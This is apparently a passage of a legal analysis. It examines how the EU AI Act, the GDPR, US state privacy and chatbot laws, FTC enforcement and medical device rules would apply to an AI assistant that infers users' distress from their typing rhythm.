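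The emotion recognition rules therefore don't cover detecting distress from what people write, which the main assistants already do, although people's words usually reveal more than their typing. The rules would probably cover a model that combined words with key timings, because part of its input would be biometric.

### Whether distress is an emotion

The Act's preamble does not list distress as an emotion. *Recital 18*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage, includes sadness, anger and shame but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A provider might argue that its model detects a health problem, not an emotion. The 2025 guidelines offer some support for this argument, since they state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

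That argument is probably too weak to rely on. The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and treats the list as open-ended. It also gives detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of a banned use, which makes sense only if inferring those states can count as inferring emotions. The definition also covers intentions, so a model that detects suicidal intent could fall under it even if that is not a feeling. But Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises care in deciding whether an inferred state is an emotion or intention.

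Even if the argument succeeded, it would help the provider little. Sorting people into groups by their biometric data is "biometric categorisation", which the Act classes as high-risk if it infers their health. The European Commission gives the example of a system that detects early disease from how patients walk. The definition exempts features that are ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but an assistant can answer questions without assessing anyone's mental health.

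Outside work and education, the rules would apply roughly as follows:

| What the model infers, and from what | Must users get notice? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Distress from typing rhythm | Yes | Yes |
| A mental disorder from typing rhythm | Yes | Yes |
| Age from typing rhythm | Yes | No |
| Distress from words | No | No |
| Distress from hours of use | Probably not | Probably not |

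The last row is an inference from the Commission's description of behavioural biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills, which doesn't seem to cover the time someone logs in. Age estimation is not high-risk because EU law doesn't class age as sensitive data. A provider could therefore start recording keystroke timings to check ages, and the high-risk rules would apply only when it used the same recordings to look for distress.

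### The ban at work and in education

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. An employer that gave staff an assistant with the distress feature switched on would probably break the law, and so might the company that supplied it.

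Whether the ban covers a student's use of software could depend on who chose it. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that recognises emotions. People may use it on their own, but a school may not require its students to use it. A chat provider would therefore have to turn off the distress feature for school and business accounts. How the ban applies when an employee uses a personal account at work is less clear. The Commission allows systems aimed at other people, such as cameras watching a stadium crowd, to pick up some employees' emotions if this is unavoidable and does not harm the employees.

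The Commission reads the exception for medical or safety reasons narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. It accepts that "safety" covers protecting life and health, so a college worried about suicides could argue that the exception applies. The college would have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and that no less intrusive method would work. Scoring every student's typing all year would be hard to defend, especially when most alarms would be false and the college could offer counselling to everyone instead.

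The ban stops an employer from analysing typing to find out which employees are depressed, even to help them. But the Commission says it doesn't cover a company that infers customers' emotions from their keystrokes to personalise advertisements. That company would still have to follow the high-risk rules and data protection law.

Another ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but it protects distressed people only in some cases. The vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the system has to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Showing a helpline banner wouldn't meet that test. Selling an expensive course to someone when they are most distressed might, but the Commission doesn't count loneliness or grievances that anyone might experience as qualifying vulnerabilities.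 Long-term mental impairments count as disabilities, so the ban could protect a person with chronic depression but not someone recently bereaved. A separate ban on manipulation might cover the bereaved person.

### Notice now, proof of accuracy later

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that this duty covers children and applies whether the system works in real time or analyses records later. The information must be clear and given no later than the first exposure. For example, a pop-up before a computer game could tell players that the game will record their faces to capture their emotions. A vague phrase in a privacy policy would probably not be enough.

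A provider can't lawfully look for distress in European users' typing without telling them, but notice alone doesn't make the system lawful. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is running, though data protection law does.

The high-risk rules are stricter but don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. From then on, the provider would have to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Until then, the Act requires a provider to tell users that it infers distress from their typing, but doesn't require it to show that the system can do this.

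A provider could not avoid these duties by responding gently. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, which includes evaluating their health or behaviour. The European Commission also counts a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A model that ran entirely on the user's phone and showed only a private banner could therefore still be high-risk. These details come from the draft guidelines, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

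### Whether an inferred mental state is health data

A system that the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The most important of these is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which forbids companies from processing certain sensitive data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies.

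The GDPR's rules on biometric data wouldn't usually cover the feature. The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone, and this provider would already know whose account it was analysing. The harder issue is whether the inference "this user seems distressed" is health data, which the GDPR defines as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status.

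Three Court of Justice rulings suggest that an inference of distress would often count as sensitive data. In 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, the court held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that this was enough to make the data sensitive. In 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*, it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

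Once a provider labels someone as possibly suicidal, the label is a statement about her mental health, and she deserves no less protection if it is wrong. The 2023 ruling is therefore a good answer to a provider who objects that a flag reveals almost nothing if only about 1% of flags are correct, whereas people who order medicine usually intend to take it.

The boundary of "health" is more open to argument. A label such as "frustrated" may describe only a passing mood, and a grieving person is not ill. It is also uncertain whether raw key timings count as health data. If any data that could reveal someone's health counted, the rule would cover most shopping and location records. The most workable reading is probably that timings become health data when a company analyses them to judge someone's mental state.

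### Consent, emergencies and automated decisions

If the label is health data, the provider needs one of the GDPR's exceptions, which don't include a business interest or a contract with the user. Explicit consent is the most realistic option. The legal conditions for consent are much like the ethical ones, so accepting the terms of service wouldn't count. The provider might need consent even to collect the timings, because the EU's ePrivacy rules generally require it before a website reads information from someone's device for purposes the service doesn't strictly need.

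The exception for protecting someone's life applies to health data only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It could cover sending an ambulance to a user who had stopped responding after an overdose, but it would not cover scoring millions of people who are able to give or refuse consent. In the 2023 Meta case, which concerned a related rule for ordinary data, the court said that a commercial social network can't use protecting life as a general, preventive reason for processing its users' data. Facebook left out the EU when it extended its suicide detection to most of the world in 2017.

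The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline banner probably doesn't have such an effect, but sending the police would, and messaging a parent might. Adding a human reviewer may not avoid the restriction. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, about a German credit-scoring company, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A person reviewing typing flags would often have little but the score to rely on. For decisions based on health data, the provider would again need explicit consent or a specific law that allowed them.

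### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it wouldn't usually apply to a chat assistant. The strictest rules come from the states.

Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) fits the hypothetical feature most closely. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health status, expressly including information a company derives from non-health data, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The Act defines collecting data to include inferring it. It also lists keystroke patterns as biometric data if they contain identifying information.

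Under that law, a company needs consent to collect health data unless the data are necessary for a service the person asked for. Inferring distress isn't necessary to help someone with a spreadsheet, so the provider would almost certainly need separate consent. Users can sue under the state's consumer protection law. As in Europe, a provider could argue that mild distress isn't a health status, but it couldn't argue that the law exempts inferences.

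State biometric laws offer limited protection against inferring distress from typing. The best known, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it covers only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Texas has a similar list, and neither state's list includes typing rhythm. California's privacy law covers keystroke patterns that can identify someone and treats inferences about people as personal information, but it mostly gives users rights to see, delete or limit the use of their data instead of requiring consent first.

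The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted against mental health companies that shared users' data. In 2023, the counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised privacy and then shared email addresses and questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The FTC reasoned that even an email address revealed who was seeking therapy. In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar allegations involving nearly 3.2 million people.

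These cases were about sharing data and breaking promises, so they don't establish that a company is barred from inferring distress for its own use. They would matter most if a provider told users that it recorded typing to stop bots and then used the recordings to assess users' mental health. In a 2023 policy statement, the FTC also counted typing patterns as biometric information and warned companies not to make claims about the accuracy of biometric technology without evidence. A company that advertised distress detection based on a study of 24 people would be taking a risk.

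### Laws that require a response to suicidal users

Some states also require chatbot companies to act when a user is suicidal. New York and California were the first to do so for companion chatbots:

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| What triggers the duty | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm |
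| Required response | Refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

Neither law requires a company to look beyond what a user writes or says. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts, but only those that a user expresses to the chatbot. Typing slowly is not expressing a suicidal thought in any ordinary sense. A company can comply by reading messages carefully and responding to them, without recording keystrokes.

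California's reporting rules provide the best argument for a wider duty. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts, and they must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". That phrase could be read as calling for every available signal, but it is a better reason to leave out typing rhythm, because no such evidence supports using it in chat assistants.

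It is also unclear which chatbots besides companion apps these laws cover. California's definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their problems could well meet this definition.

An Illinois law signed in August 2025 prohibits licensed professionals who provide therapy from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The restriction does not cover general assistants, so a therapist could be barred from using a tool with a client that a chat provider could offer to the same person.

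### When the feature becomes a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. EU law covers software meant to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat disease, and American law covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or other conditions. A provider could probably present a typing model as a wellness feature if the assistant used it to show a banner suggesting a break after a long night, but regulators would have good reason to treat the same model as a diagnostic device if the banner told users that their typing indicated depression.

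The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products, such as stress management apps, if their makers don't claim to detect or treat a disease. Models that claim to predict suicide risk are harder to classify. Suicide risk isn't a disease, but it is difficult to call these models low-risk because they can do serious harm by wrongly reassuring someone in danger. A disclaimer wouldn't necessarily exempt such a product from regulation, because regulators can also look at how a company advertises and designs it.

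Providers have a strong incentive to present their tools as wellness products, because a medical device needs evidence that it works for its intended users, and typing models for chat assistants lack that evidence. But in Europe, providers that avoid medical claims cannot use the medical exception to the workplace and education ban, because the exception covers only certified devices. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus also sets a separate timetable for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, with high-risk duties starting in August 2028.

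### Duties to protect users and limits on profiling them

These laws conflict less than they seem to. The New York and California duties start when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, while the strictest limits in Europe and Washington apply when a company infers someone's condition from data they gave for another purpose. A provider can mostly satisfy both by responding well to what users tell it. The resulting record may still count as health data under European law, so the provider needs a legal basis for keeping it or showing it to a reviewer.

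Lawsuits could push companies further. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their case against OpenAI that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If courts treat flags as proof that a company knew about a danger, companies will be under pressure to respond to every flag. A company that used a model to infer distress from typing would then have to respond to a very large number of false alarms or leave a record of ignored warnings that could be used in a future lawsuit. A cautious company might decide it is safer not to measure typing at all.

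Lawmakers could permit more detection. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process sensitive data without consent to protect children and adults at risk, when asking for consent would undermine the protection. For an adult, the organisation must already have reasonable cause to suspect that the person needs care, is at risk of harm and can't protect themselves. That could justify acting on a worrying message, but could hardly justify scoring everyone's typing to find people who might be at risk.

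The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with a similar conflict over age. It requires online platforms to protect minors but states that this duty doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to work out who is a minor. The chatbot laws in New York and California have no equivalent provision about distress. Adding one would make clear that a company that responds properly to what its users write doesn't also have to monitor how they type.
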